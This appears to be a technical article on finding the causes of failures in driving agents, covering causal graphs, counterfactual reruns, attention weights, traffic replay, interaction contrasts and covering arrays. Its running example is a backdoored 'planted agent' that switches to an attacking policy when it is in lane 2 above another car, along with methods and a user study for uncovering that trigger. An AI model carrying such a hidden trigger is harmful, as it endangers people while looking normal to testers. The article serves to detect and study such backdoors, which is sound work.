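Experts can draw a causal graph by hand, but causal discovery algorithms try to infer it from the data. Giamattei and colleagues describe three assumptions behind many of these algorithms. The first is that once a variable's direct causes are known, nothing else except its own effects gives further information about it. The second is that if two variables look independent, the graph does not connect them, rather than connecting them through influences that cancel out. The third is that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. Even if all three hold, several graphs may fit the data equally well. For example, a chain from density to the trigger to a crash implies the same pattern of independence as the reverse chain, and only the timing rules out the reverse.

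Giamattei and colleagues use causal discovery in CART, a test generator for simulated driving. CART learns a causal graph from earlier tests, uses it to predict what would happen if one input changed, and then runs only the most promising new test. A prediction takes about seven seconds, while a simulated test takes about nine minutes. In experiments with the driving system Pylot, CART found 13.65 violations per two-hour session when it started from 100 random tests, compared with 9.45 for the best competing method and 5.25 for random testing. When CART started from only 39 tests, it found 10.95, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the best competing method.

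Giamattei and colleagues concluded from the graph and the test results that collisions with other vehicles came mainly from the car's target speed, the weather and the presence of other vehicles, especially one ahead in the same lane. At high speed in rain, the car could hardly avoid a vehicle that slowed down in front of it. This account of how several conditions combine is plausible and useful to test.

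The graph also has an arrow from road type to target speed, which Giamattei and colleagues take as a sign that road type is a confounder. This is doubtful, because target speed is one of the sixteen inputs that the test generator sets. The road cannot influence it unless the generator links the two, so the arrow probably reflects how the generator chose its tests, or chance. In purely random tests, the generator chooses each input independently of the others, so a simple comparison of fast and slow tests measures the effect of speed. For the same reason, a log of random tests is better evidence about the effects of those inputs than a log of ordinary driving. This doesn't apply to the agent's lane, which the agent keeps choosing during the run.

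Tang and colleagues learn a separate graph for each run. They divide the area around the tested car into 32 zones and record, moment by moment, which zones contain another vehicle. Five more variables describe what the car is doing, and two record whether it or another vehicle caused a collision. Their algorithm, LiNGAM, treats each variable as a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. It can find the direction of an arrow only when the noise is continuous and does not follow a bell curve. But all 39 variables are either 0 or 1, so the noise cannot be continuous.

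A weighted sum also describes conjunctive conditions badly. The best linear fit to the invented log is roughly

crash rate = −0.02 + 0.28 × (lane 2) + 0.52 × (above),

where each condition counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. It predicts a crash rate of 50% for "above" without lane 2, although the log has 2%. It also gives a negative crash rate when neither condition holds. A graph based on this fit would have arrows from both conditions to the collision, which is correct, but the weights would suggest that each is dangerous by itself.

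Causal influences are also hard to detect in recordings of real traffic. In *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, Howard and Kunze (2023) studied 3,396 scenes from German highways, each with a leading car, a car following it and an unrelated car in another lane. A good method should find that the leader influences the follower and find no influence involving the third car. Howard and Kunze point out that such influences change from moment to moment and are rarely visible, while many discovery methods rely on them being constant and frequent.

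Howard and Kunze therefore simulated what would have happened if drivers had not changed speed. They counted the leader as influencing the follower if the follower would have hit the leader without slowing down, but only because the leader had slowed first. Their best version reached an F1 score of 0.649, where 1 is perfect and a high score requires both good precision and good recall. The best method that used recordings alone scored about 0.2 lower, and random guessing scored lower still by a similar amount. The comparison favours simulation, but Howard and Kunze had no independent record of who influenced whom, and assumed the right answers from how they had selected the scenes.

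### Checking a learned graph

Accurate predictions of new tests are little help in deciding which graph has the right arrows. CART predicted how close a test would come to violating the requirements with an error of 5–6%, compared with about 15% for a method based on ordinary machine learning. But Giamattei and colleagues found no significant difference in error among five discovery algorithms, which can produce different graphs.

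Giamattei and colleagues also found that 100 and 150 tests produced identical graphs, and concluded that 100 were enough to closely approximate the "true" causal model. The agreement suggests that the graph did not depend on a few unusual tests. But if an important variable is missing from the first 100 tests, it is missing from the next 50 as well, and the algorithm can produce the same wrong graph both times.

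Tang and colleagues checked 200 graphs with DoWhy, a software package for causal analysis. One check adds a randomly generated variable as if it were a common cause and recalculates the effect. Another recalculates the effect after discarding a random part of the data. A large change in the estimated effect, indicated by a p-value below 0.05, would be a warning sign. The p-values averaged 0.918 for the first check and 0.869 for the second, so the estimates were generally stable.

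The earlier figures for "behind another car" show how a false cause can pass both checks. Traffic density alone produced the difference in crash rates. If nobody had recorded density, adding a column of coin flips would leave the difference at about 30 percentage points, because the flips are unrelated to traffic. Discarding a random fifth of the runs would also leave it there, even though the true effect is zero. A hidden confounder biases the estimate because it is related to both the condition and the failure, and neither check introduces a variable like that.

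A simulator with known causes provides a more demanding check. McDuff, Song and colleagues (2021) built a simulated city, *CausalCity*, in which they decide which cars follow which. They can then compare an algorithm's answers with the truth, and they can add confounders such as the weather or the time of day. The planted switch in Highway allows a similar comparison for triggers.

When the true cause is unknown, an analyst can still calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a correlation. In the invented log, runs with "lane 2 and above" crash 45 times as often as the rest. If the condition had no effect and one hidden factor were responsible, that factor would have to be at least 45 times as common in those runs as in the others. It would also have to be present in about 90% of them, since 90% crash. Runs in dense traffic crash only about 4.6 times as often as the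 others, and the trigger, which is 5.8 times as common in dense runs, accounts for the whole difference.

Weather or time of day would rarely correlate with the agent's position strongly enough to produce a ratio of 45. The agent's own policy could produce one that high, as in the imagined case where the green car enters lane 2 beside another car only when a fast car is approaching from behind. To rule out that explanation, someone has to place the green car beside the other car in lane 2 with the road behind it empty.

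## Changing a condition and running the simulation again

Searching recordings only helps if the right situation occurred in one of them. Amitai and colleagues report that when A3 asked ASQ-IT for clips of the green car above another car in any lane, most of the results showed the green car in lane 2. With a simulator, an experimenter can create the missing situation in a counterfactual run.

### The procedure

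1. Restore the run to a moment just before the suspected condition first held.
2. Continue without changing anything, and check that the fault and the failure come back.
3. Restore the same moment again and make one change.
4. Recompute all the candidate conditions to see which ones hold after the change.
5. Let the run continue for as long as the unchanged one did.
6. Compare what the agent did in the two runs.

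The restored state has to include the agent's memory and the random seed as well as the cars' positions and speeds. The simulator that Déletang and colleagues describe keeps both for every step. For the planted agent, the memory includes which policy is in control. If policy B is still in control from the previous run, the green car will attack no matter what the experimenter changes. The same happens if the experimenter makes the change after the switch to policy B.

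The unchanged repeat is necessary because many driving programs don't behave identically twice. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a testbed that turns recorded drives into simulations. When they repeated runs without changing anything, the outcome changed from a collision to no collision, or the reverse, in about 5% of runs with one driving program and 6% with another. If a crash doesn't recur in the unchanged repeat, its absence from a changed run is only weak evidence that the changed condition caused it.

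### One crash, two changes

Suppose the green car is in lane 3 behind a slower blue car and moves up into lane 2 to overtake it. The blue car is 9 metres ahead when the green car crosses the line between the lanes. If "above" means that a car in a lower lane is within 10 metres along the road, "lane 2" and "above" become true in the same frame. The green car steers toward the blue car and hits it two seconds later. Because both conditions began together, the recording cannot show which of them mattered.

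The experimenter resets the simulation to the frame before the green car crosses the line. They could then move the blue car back 40 metres. The blue car is then 31 metres behind the green car and moving more slowly, so the green car enters lane 2 with no car below it. Alternatively, they could shift both cars down a lane by adding 4 metres to each car's y value. The green car then moves up from lane 4 into lane 3, with the blue car below it in lane 4.

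| Run | Lane 2 | Above | Planted agent | Explanations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | true | true | attacks | none |
| Blue car moved 40 metres back | true | false | drives normally | lane 2 alone, either one |
| Both cars moved down a lane | false | true | drives normally | above alone, either one |

Either change also rules out "no external trigger", because the attack stopped when only the cars' positions changed.

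These results depend on the conditions matching the table, so the procedure includes recomputing them. Policy A was changing lanes to pass the blue car. With no car left to pass, it may steer back into lane 3, and then neither condition holds and the run doesn't test "lane 2". The experimenter can prevent this by placing the green car in the middle of lane 2, both in this run and in a comparison run where the blue car stays below it.

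How far the experimenter moves the car also matters. If "dense traffic" means at least eight other cars within 50 metres, and there were exactly eight, moving the blue car back by 60 metres would leave it 51 metres behind and make the traffic count as light. If the attack then stopped, the experimenter could not tell whether the change in "above" or the change in density had stopped it.

An attack also needs a target, so it is best to have another car within reach in every run, for example in lane 1. If "lane 2" alone were the trigger, policy B would take over after the blue car had moved back, but the green car might look normal because there would be no other car nearby to steer at. A car in lane 1 is higher on the screen than the green one, so it doesn't make "above" true.

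### Measuring the attack instead of the crash

The most obvious change is to delete the blue car that the green one hit. This prevents the collision, but it would do so whatever the cause, even if policy A had misjudged a gap and hit the blue car by accident. The blue car passes the but-for test in both cases, although its position triggered an attack in only one of them.

The agent's behaviour is a better outcome to compare. In Highway, the experimenter could compare whether and when the green car starts turning towards another car. If the agent plans a path ahead, the experimenter can make an even more direct comparison by stopping at one frame, giving the agent the scene with and without an object, and comparing the two plans. No crash has to happen, and the other drivers have no time to react.

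### Measured effects against attention weights

*Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) makes this comparison in more than 80,000 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. The driving program it studies, PlanT 2.0, receives a list of surrounding objects, a map and a route, and plans a speed and a path. PlanT 2.0 is a transformer, a type of neural network that uses attention weights to control how much each input feeds into each part of the output. Because these weights are easy to read off, people often treat a high weight as a sign that an object influenced the plan. The paper tests whether this shortcut is reliable.

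Each scene was a single frame. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed one object at a time, left everything else alone and calculated the object's relevance as

relevance = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, Δpath / 1.5 m),

where Δv is the change in planned speed and Δpath is the average distance between matching points on the two planned paths. They counted an object as relevant if the result was greater than 1. For example, if removing a slow car raised the planned speed from 3 to 8 metres per second and shifted the path by 0.3 metres, the two ratios would be 2.5 and 0.2, so the car's relevance would be 2.5.

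The two divisors are noise levels. PlanT's plan changes slightly when the same objects appear in a different order in its input, which should make no difference. In 99% of cases, reordering changed the speed by no more than 2.0 metres per second and the path by no more than 1.5 metres. Smaller changes after removing an object could therefore be due to the input order.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez then tried to identify the relevant objects from attention alone. They used the attention weights in three ways: taking only the network's last layer, adding up all the layers, and multiplying the layers together to follow how information passes through the network. In each case they ranked the objects by attention and selected those above the first sharp drop. No method found all the relevant objects, and using only the last layer did worst. Adding the layers found more relevant objects than multiplying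 them, but also selected more irrelevant ones.

The table shows the results of adding the layers. Recall is the share of relevant objects that attention selected, and precision is the share of selected objects that were relevant. "Single-lane" means one lane in each direction.

| Measure | Single-lane, straight | Multi-lane, straight | Single-lane, intersection | Multi-lane, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
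| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects | none in the data | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object selected | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects selected | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

The recall and precision figures come from different settings of the "sharp drop", each chosen to give the best result, so no single setting achieved both.

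On a straight single-lane road, attention almost always selected the one object that mattered, but nearly three quarters of the objects it selected had no measurable effect. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez explain that attention tends to focus on the car directly ahead, whether or not that car is slow enough to matter. This may be because PlanT learned by imitating a rule-based driver that sets its speed by the car ahead. At one intersection, attention selected a car ahead that was already leaving and missed one that was crossing PlanT's path.

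The study is good evidence against reading attention weights as causes, though its measure has limits. An object that slows the car by 1.5 metres per second counts as irrelevant, so some objects that seem to have been given too much attention may have a small but real effect. Removing one object at a time can also miss redundant causes. If two stopped cars are close together in the same lane, removing either one still leaves a reason to brake, so both may look irrelevant unless the experimenter removes them together.

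Attention would not help with the planted agent, because the switch to policy B is ordinary code outside both neural networks and could not be found in either network's weights.

### Deleting, moving or slowing a car

Deleting an object works well in a single frame, but has side effects once the simulation continues. Cars that were stuck behind the deleted one speed up, and traffic becomes lighter. In Highway, the agent's table has room for only four other cars, so deleting one may add a car that the agent couldn't observe before.

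Moving a car keeps the number of cars the same, but the moved car may end up in front of another driver, who then brakes. A car moved behind the green car also drops out of the agent's table, just as if the experimenter had deleted it.

Slowing a car takes time and may not remove the condition, although it looks more natural than speeding one up. In the example, the blue car is 9 metres ahead of the green one. If the blue car brakes, the green car has to pass it and will be "above" it until the green car is more than 10 metres in front. Speeding the blue car up would work better, because it only has to gain a little over a metre.

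When the suspected trigger is an event, such as a car cutting in, another option is to keep the car in the simulation and cancel the cut-in. If the experimenter deletes the car and the agent stops misbehaving, either the cut-in or the car's mere presence could have been responsible. Keeping the car in its own lane removes only the cut-in.

Moving the agent itself carries another risk, because some agents use their position as a kind of memory. Déletang and colleagues showed this in a maze where a cue at the start indicated which way to turn at the end. They compared an agent that had internal memory with one that had none, and both turned the correct way at least 97% of the time. When they pushed each agent across the corridor to the opposite wall halfway through, the agent with memory still chose correctly with probability 0.996. The probability for the agent without memory fell to 0.107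 after one cue and 0.004 after the other, because it had been walking along the wall on the correct side and turning that way at the end.

Shifting the green car down a lane could have a similar effect if the agent driving it used the car's lane to keep track of something. The agent's behaviour would change because it had lost that information, even if being in lane 2 had never been dangerous. One way to check is to shift the agent by a lane in ordinary runs without the suspected trigger. If its driving changes there too, the shift is a poor way to test whether being in lane 2 caused the failure.

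### Replaying the other drivers or letting them react

After the change, the other cars can repeat their recorded movements exactly, or a traffic model can control them so that they respond to the agent. Replay keeps everything else literally the same, but once the agent departs from its recorded path, the other cars don't react and may drive into it.

Li and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran four driving programs in 55 scenes, once with replayed traffic and once with reactive traffic, in which cars followed their recorded paths until something blocked them, then braked. They counted a collision as the tested car's fault unless that car was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. In 656 pairs of runs, collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with reactive traffic. Nearly all of those 195 were rear-end collisions,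 and only 6% came after the tested car had braked hard. Collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139, but the change was not statistically significant.

An analyst who used replay and counted every crash would blame the agent for many collisions that the replay itself caused. For example, if moving the blue car back stops the attack and the green car then slows down in lane 2, a replayed car behind may run into it. The run would then end in a collision, as the original did, and the condition "above" would appear to have made no difference.

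Replay also has advantages. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with reactive traffic but tests with replay, because test results with reactive traffic would depend on the accuracy of the traffic model as well as the performance of the tested program. *DriveE2E* (2025) also uses replay, because it is realistic and others can reproduce the results, but lists as a limitation that the replayed traffic does not react.

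The worry about traffic models is justified. When Li and colleagues replaced their reactive traffic with a few cars that followed a standard rule for keeping their distance, the outcome of about half of the runs changed, either from a crash to no crash or the reverse. The replacement changed both the number of cars and how they drove, so it is unclear which mattered more. Li and colleagues also haven't tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces rule-following cars with ones that learned from data, to try to make their reactions more realistic.

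For finding a trigger, the choice between replayed and reactive traffic depends mainly on how soon the outcome follows the change. The planted agent starts its attack almost at once, before other drivers could react much to the change, so replay is adequate if the analyst records the start of the attack as the outcome. Reactive traffic is better if the outcome is a crash several seconds later. Running both is also worthwhile, because if the attack stops in both, the result doesn't depend on the traffic model.

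Replay also distorts the simulation less when the replayed car is in front. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) reconstructs real crashes with the driving system Apollo controlling the rear car, while the car in front follows a preset path. This is a reasonable simplification because drivers rarely respond to a car behind them. Zhou's method searches 60,480 combinations of speed, distance and braking for dangerous ones, but it doesn't test which of these factors caused a given crash.

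### Scenes the agent never met in training

A change can also create a situation so unfamiliar that the agent fails for a new reason. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a reward that always lay in the southern quarter of a room. Its probability of success was 0.986 with the reward there, but fell to 0.711 when the reward was in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. Another agent, trained with rewards all over the room, succeeded almost every time wherever the reward was. Moving the reward north makes the first agent fail more often, but that can't explain a failure that happened with the reward in the south.

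A simple precaution is to choose changes that produce situations already in the recordings. The invented log has 100 runs that start in lane 2 with no car below and 50 that start above another car in a different lane. Neither change to the overtaking run therefore puts the planted agent in an unusual position, but placing it a metre from another car would.

Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, deal with a similar problem when they make safe scenes dangerous. They change one vehicle's behaviour and let a learned traffic model control how the others respond. Changing a vehicle that has little to do with the tested car gives unrealistic scenes, they argue, because the vehicle has to behave very oddly to make any difference. They therefore look for the vehicle whose careful driving is preventing the most danger. For two vehicles on crossing paths, the score is

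danger = relative speed / (difference in arrival times + 0.5).

At a relative speed of 10 metres per second, a vehicle scores 5 if it would reach the point where the paths cross 1.5 seconds before or after the tested car, and 10 if the gap would be half a second. Jing and colleagues then guide the chosen vehicle so that it reaches that point at the same time as the tested car. A collision in the new scene shows that this vehicle could have caused one. It is little evidence of why an agent failed in a recorded run, because the method is designed to produce a collision.

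When an agent drives by camera, the edited scene also has to look right. *RECAST* (2026) compares two ways of drawing another vehicle in a simulation built from real recordings. With the same background, the same driving program had no collisions in 22.2% of runs with one version of the vehicle and 63.0% with the other. If an experimenter moved a badly drawn car and the crashes stopped, the change in position might not be the reason.

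Li and colleagues handle this by marking which moments of a run to trust. For each of two driving programs, they measured how far the car could move sideways from its recorded path before the program's ability to detect objects fell below 90% of its original level. The limit was 3 metres for one and 2 metres for the other. They also required the car's heading to stay within 10 degrees of the recording. In the runs with reactive traffic, 64% of the collisions that were the tested car's fault happened at trusted moments, and they report the others separately. Shifting a car by a whole lane, as in the Highway example, would exceed both distance limits, but the Highway agent reads coordinates instead of images, so the problem doesn't arise there.

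### Sampling many alternatives at once

Changing one thing at a time requires a list of possible causes. An older method, CEMA, instead generates many versions of what might have happened and looks for patterns. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues designed it to answer passengers' questions, such as why a self-driving car changed lanes (*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2024).

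CEMA goes back to before the lane change and simulates 100 alternative worlds. In each one, it picks a possible destination and path for every other vehicle, choosing likelier ones more often. It then fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict from the other vehicles' behaviour whether the car changes lanes. CEMA treats the features with the largest weights as the main causes.

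In one scenario, another vehicle cut in front of the car and slowed down to turn right. CEMA correctly ranked the slowing vehicle as a leading cause of the car's lane change. It also found the main causes when Gyevnar and colleagues increased the number of vehicles to 20, which gave 180 features, most of them irrelevant. The results were similar with fewer simulated worlds and with less accurate predictions of the other drivers. Gyevnar and colleagues judged correctness by agreement with experts' explanations of four scenarios.

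This is stronger evidence than a correlation in ordinary recordings, because CEMA varies the other drivers' plans itself. But the final step is still a correlation, and many features vary together. A vehicle that is about to turn right will also brake and be slower than the tested car, so the regression can't reliably separate the effects of these three features. "Slower than the tested car" also depends on the tested car's own speed. If that car accelerates after changing lanes, the feature may partly be a result of the lane change.

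For the planted agent, CEMA would probably give positive weights to both "lane 2" and "above", and it would have the same drawback as the linear fit to the invented log. It would be a good way to find candidates, which an experimenter could then change one at a time.

In a survey, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations about as highly as the best ones written by other people. This suggests that the explanations are clear and believable, but a wrong explanation can also be believable.

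### When nobody can rerun the driver

All of this assumes that the experimenter can run the agent again. Without access to the agent, the experimenter has to use a model instead. Déletang and colleagues give the example of an agent that took a red reward from a room on one side, and ask what it would have taken if the door on the other side had been open. They trained two stand-in agents, one that preferred red and one that preferred green, and calculated a probability of 0.992 that the original would have taken red again. This answer depends on the original being like one of the stand-ins. They point out that there is no basis for an answer without some knowledge of similar agents.

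*Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) presents SimCARS-v2, which tests whether one human driver's action in a recording caused another's. The method uses the second driver's behaviour to estimate how much that driver cared about speed, distance, changing lanes and avoiding collisions at that moment. It then plans the second driver's actions twice, once with the first driver acting as recorded and once with the first driver continuing as before. If the two plans differ by more than a set threshold, the method counts the first driver's action as a cause.

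In one recorded scene, a driver accelerated just before another merged from a slip road. In a simulation without that acceleration, the merging driver had to slow down first or risk a collision. SimCARS-v2 therefore identified the acceleration as having affected the merge.

Howard and colleagues tested the method on 115 scenes from German highways, each with two cars close together in one lane and other, unrelated cars. When they required some minimum difference between the plans, the best F1 score was 0.768. Only one version of their earlier method scored higher. As in their earlier work, they assumed the right answers based on how they had chosen the scenes.

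In one failure, SimCARS-v2 reported that one driver had influenced another, which was probably true, but the second driver's plan went off the road in both simulated worlds. The method found a cause because the plans differed, even though neither plan made sense. A score based only on the final answers would count this as a success. Anyone comparing two simulated runs should therefore watch both, not just check whether they differ.

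### When a model generates the world

Some researchers now use driving world models in place of conventional simulators. These are neural networks that take recent video from a car's camera and a planned path, and generate video of what the camera would show next. Giving such a model the start of a recorded drive and a different path does not produce a valid counterfactual run, for reasons that Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*

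Suppose a red car came out of a side street after the recording's first second and a half. A model that sees only that first part has no way to know about the red car, so it may generate a convincing video without it. Zhang and colleagues express the difference as

P(*Y* | *H*, *a′*) against P(*Y* under *a′* | *H*, *F*⁺),

where *Y* is the video that follows, *H* is the shared beginning, *a′* is the new path and *F*⁺ is what the camera actually recorded afterwards. The expression on the left describes what might happen on the new path in any drive that began this way. The one on the right describes what would have happened in this particular drive, and it requires the rest of the recording.

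To measure the gap, Zhang and colleagues used CARLA to run each scene three times. In the first run, the car followed its original path and the event occurred, such as a vehicle coming out of a side street or cutting in. In the second, the event occurred in the same way, but the car sped up, slowed down or stopped. In the third, the car drove as it did in the second, but the event did not occur. The other vehicle was still there, but the experimenters had postponed its manoeuvre until after the clip ended.

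The run without the event provides a baseline that a simple before-and-after comparison lacks. Speeding up changes the whole camera view, so a generated video will differ from the original recording whether or not it includes the event. Zhang and colleagues used both reference runs to score each video from 0 (matching the run without the event) to 1 (matching the run with it). A score of 0.5 meant that the video was equally similar to both.

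Across 186 cases, two world models averaged 0.38 and 0.31 on one measure of image similarity, so their videos were closer to a world in which the event never happened. Zhang and colleagues then copied what the camera had recorded into the new viewpoint and let the models fill in the rest, which raised the averages to 0.70 and 0.67. When they instead copied images from half a second earlier, the scores stayed close to their original values, which suggests that the improvement came from information about that particular event.

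A world model on its own would therefore be a poor way to test the planted agent. If the generated video showed no attack, the model might have left out the blue car. Highway avoids this problem because it can restore every car exactly.

The improved method has the same weakness as replayed traffic, since it assumes everyone else would have behaved as they did in the recording. Zhang and colleagues limit the method to about a second after the change, roughly a driver's reaction time. Over a longer period, a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down would keep walking in the generated video.

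## Comparing a combined condition with each factor alone

In the overtaking run, the attack stopped when the experimenter moved the blue car back, and also when both cars started one lane lower. Each change removed one factor and kept the other. If the attack continued with another agent after each change made separately, either factor might be enough by itself, or neither might matter. To find out which, the experimenter would need a run without either factor. In Highway, that means starting both cars one lane lower and moving the blue car back 40 metres, so the green car enters lane 3 with no car below it.

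| Lane 2 removed | Above removed | Both removed | Conclusion for this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | no attack | no attack | The attack required both factors |
| no attack | attack | no attack | Lane 2 was the trigger |
| attack | no attack | no attack | Above was the trigger |
| attack | attack | no attack | Either factor was enough |
| attack | attack | attack | Neither factor was the trigger |

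The planted agent gives the results in the first row. The run without both factors matters most when the attack continues after each factor is removed alone, because only that run distinguishes "either" from "neither". In the other cases it is mainly a check. If the attack stops when one factor is removed but returns when both are, removing both has probably created a new reason to attack, or chance affected one of the runs.

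The conclusions apply only to the two factors the experimenter removed. Suppose a different agent attacks in lane 2 only when driving faster than 25 metres per second, and it drove at 28 in all four runs. The results would match the second row, and "lane 2" would look like the whole trigger.

### The two-by-two experiment

To find a rule for the agent, the experimenter can set up many runs with each combination of the two factors, for example 100 with both, 100 with lane 2 only, 100 with above only and 100 with neither. Everything else, such as traffic density and speed, should vary the same way in all four groups. Because the experimenter places the green car, its lane no longer depends on whatever made policy A choose it.

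The runs outside lane 2 should be split evenly between lanes 1 and 3, since a car in lane 4 cannot be above another. If they all used lane 3 and the switch to policy B actually worked in both middle lanes, every "above only" run would contain the trigger, and the lane would wrongly seem not to matter.

Suppose the collision rates are 90% with both factors and 2% in each of the other groups. In lane 2, being above another car raises the rate by 90 − 2 = 88 percentage points. Outside lane 2, it raises the rate by 2 − 2 = 0. The difference between these two effects is the *interaction contrast*:

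contrast = both − lane 2 only − above only + neither = 90 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 88.

The table shows what the same experiment would find for each possible trigger.

| Actual trigger | Both | Lane 2 only | Above only | Neither | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane 2 and above | 90% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 88 |
| Above alone | 90% | 2% | 90% | 2% | 0 |
| Lane 2 alone | 90% | 90% | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Either one | 90% | 90% | 90% | 2% | −88 |
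| Neither | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 |

A positive contrast means the factors' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. A negative contrast means it is smaller, as when either factor alone is enough to cause the failure and adding the second changes nothing.

A contrast of 0 means only that the effect of one factor doesn't depend on the other. It fits "above alone", "lane 2 alone" and "neither". It would also fit an agent with collision rates of 58% with both factors, 30% with either one alone and 2% with neither, since each factor adds 28 points whether or not the other is present. To find out which factor matters, the experimenter has to look at the four rates.

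Reporting only the average effect of each factor also fails to distinguish "and" from "or". For "lane 2 and above", being above another car adds 88 points in lane 2 and nothing elsewhere, an average of 44. For "either one", it adds nothing in lane 2 and 88 points elsewhere, which is also an average of 44. Being in lane 2 has an average effect of 44 points in both cases too.

A contrast between 0 and 88 often means that one of the groups is a mixture. If the switch worked in lanes 2 and 3, the 50 "above only" runs in lane 3 would crash 90% of the time and the 50 in lane 1 would crash 2% of the time. The group's overall crash rate would be 46%, and the contrast would be 90 − 2 − 46 + 2 = 44. Splitting the group by lane would show the two different crash rates.

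When the contrast is smaller, the conclusion can also depend on whether the analyst compares differences or ratios. Suppose the failure rate is 50% with both factors, 10% with either one alone and 2% with neither. The contrast is 32 percentage points, which suggests that the factors reinforce each other. But the ratios show no such reinforcement, because each factor multiplies the risk by five whether or not the other is present. For the planted agent, both measures agree, because being above another car multiplies the risk by 45 in lane 2 and doesn't change it elsewhere. With 100 runs per group, chance is very unlikely to produce a gap as large as 90% against 2%, but smaller gaps need confidence intervals.

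### How A3 separated the factors

Participant A3 had to find these combinations in recordings. After watching the first two clips, A3 planned to look for clips of the green car above another car in lane 2, to reproduce the fault. A3 also planned to look for clips of it above another car outside lane 2, which could refute a hypothesis. Amitai and colleagues report that A3's confidence was then 5 out of 7, because A3 had seen only two clips.

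A3 first searched for clips that started in lane 2 and "above", and the car seemed to lose control in them. A3 next ran the query for "above" in any lane, which returned mostly lane 2 clips. ASQ-IT shows up to four clips at a time, chosen at random from those that match. If its library resembled the invented log, in which 200 of the 250 "above" runs were in lane 2, all four clips would come from lane 2 about 41% of the time. Those clips might show four attacks in a row, which would look like good evidence for "above" alone but would fit "lane 2 and above" just as well.

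A3 therefore began specifying the lanes in which a clip should start and end, such as lane 3 to lane 4. This was a good choice because a car can make that move without entering lane 2, whereas it would have to cross lane 2 to get from lane 1 to lane 3. A3 had to try other lanes by name because ASQ-IT had no option for "not in lane 2", which participants later asked for.

A3 also tested "lane 2 alone" during the search and ruled it out with another query. After seven queries and 28 clips, A3 correctly answered "lane 2 and above", with a confidence of 6. The search took about eight minutes.

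Five other participants used HIGHLIGHTS, a system that picks clips it rates as important and doesn't accept queries. Four of them included the correct trigger among their first hypotheses, but three of those four later replaced it with a more general answer that was only partly right. Participants complained that they couldn't get the clips they needed to refute a hypothesis, and one said that even 100 more videos of the same behaviour wouldn't help. One of the five HIGHLIGHTS users finally gave the exact trigger, compared with four of the eight ASQ-IT users, but these groups are too small to compare the two systems reliably. Settling on "above" is an easy mistake to make, because every clip of a planted attack fits it and only a clip of normal driving above another car can refute it.

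### Mackie's account of a cause

It can make sense to call "lane 2" or "above" a cause of an attack even if neither is enough to start one. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie discusses a similar case, in which experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit wasn't sufficient, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and no well-placed sprinkler. It wasn't necessary either, because an overturned oil stove could have started a fire. But it was an indispensable part of a combination that was sufficient. Mackie calls this an *inus condition*, an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

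In Mackie's notation, *A* is an inus condition of a result *P* if

(*A* and *X*) or *Y*

is necessary and sufficient for *P*, and neither *A* nor *X* is sufficient by itself. For a collision in Highway, *A* could be "above another car". *X* would then be "in lane 2", together with whatever stops the other car from getting away. *Y* covers all the other ways to crash, such as policy A misjudging a gap. "Lane 2" is an inus condition for the same reason, with the roles of the two factors exchanged.

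The start of an attack is a simpler case because the planted agent has only one trigger. There is therefore no *Y*, and the combination is both necessary and sufficient. Mackie calls each part of such a combination "at least" an inus condition.

According to Mackie, someone who says that *A* caused *P* on a particular occasion often implies four things:

- *A* is at least an inus condition of *P*.
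- *A* was present.
- The other conditions in *X* were present too.
- No other sufficient combination was present, unless it also included *A*.

The last of these fails if the agent has two triggers and both occur at once, which is known as overdetermination in formal theories.

Mackie's account assumes that some combination of conditions guarantees the result. "Lane 2 and above" guarantees an attack by the planted agent, but only 90% of the attacks end in a collision. A more complete *X* might include the other car's speed and the gaps around it. If the outcome still depends partly on chance in the simulator, no list of conditions will guarantee a collision, and the analyst has to compare rates, as in the two-by-two experiment.

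### Testing ten factors

Ten true-or-false factors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so testing each one 100 times would take 102,400 runs. Software testers face the same problem when a program has many settings. They look for a *minimal failure-causing combination*, which makes the program fail although no smaller part of it does. For the planted agent, that combination is "lane 2 and above".

A *covering array* is a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any small group of factors, usually two or three. Tutorial slides from NIST (2019), the US standards institute, show that ten factors form 120 different groups of three. Each group has eight possible settings, so there are 960 settings to cover. Each test covers 120 of them, and LogiGear Magazine gives an array that covers all 960 in 13 tests.

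Six runs are enough to test every pair of the ten conditions in all four combinations of true and false. In run 1, all ten conditions are false. Each condition is then true in exactly three of the other five runs, with a different three for each condition, which is possible because there are ten ways to choose three runs out of five. Two different choices always overlap, so any two conditions are both true in at least one run. Each is also true in some run where the other is false, and run 1 covers the case in which both are false.

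Suppose "lane 2" is true in runs 2, 3 and 4, and "above" in runs 4, 5 and 6. The planted agent then attacks only in run 4. Six of the ten conditions are true in that run, and they form 15 pairs. None of the six can be the trigger by itself, because each was also true in two runs without an attack. Twelve of the pairs also occurred in runs without an attack, which leaves three. The experimenter can find the trigger by testing these in three more runs, with just one pair true in each, for a total of nine runs.

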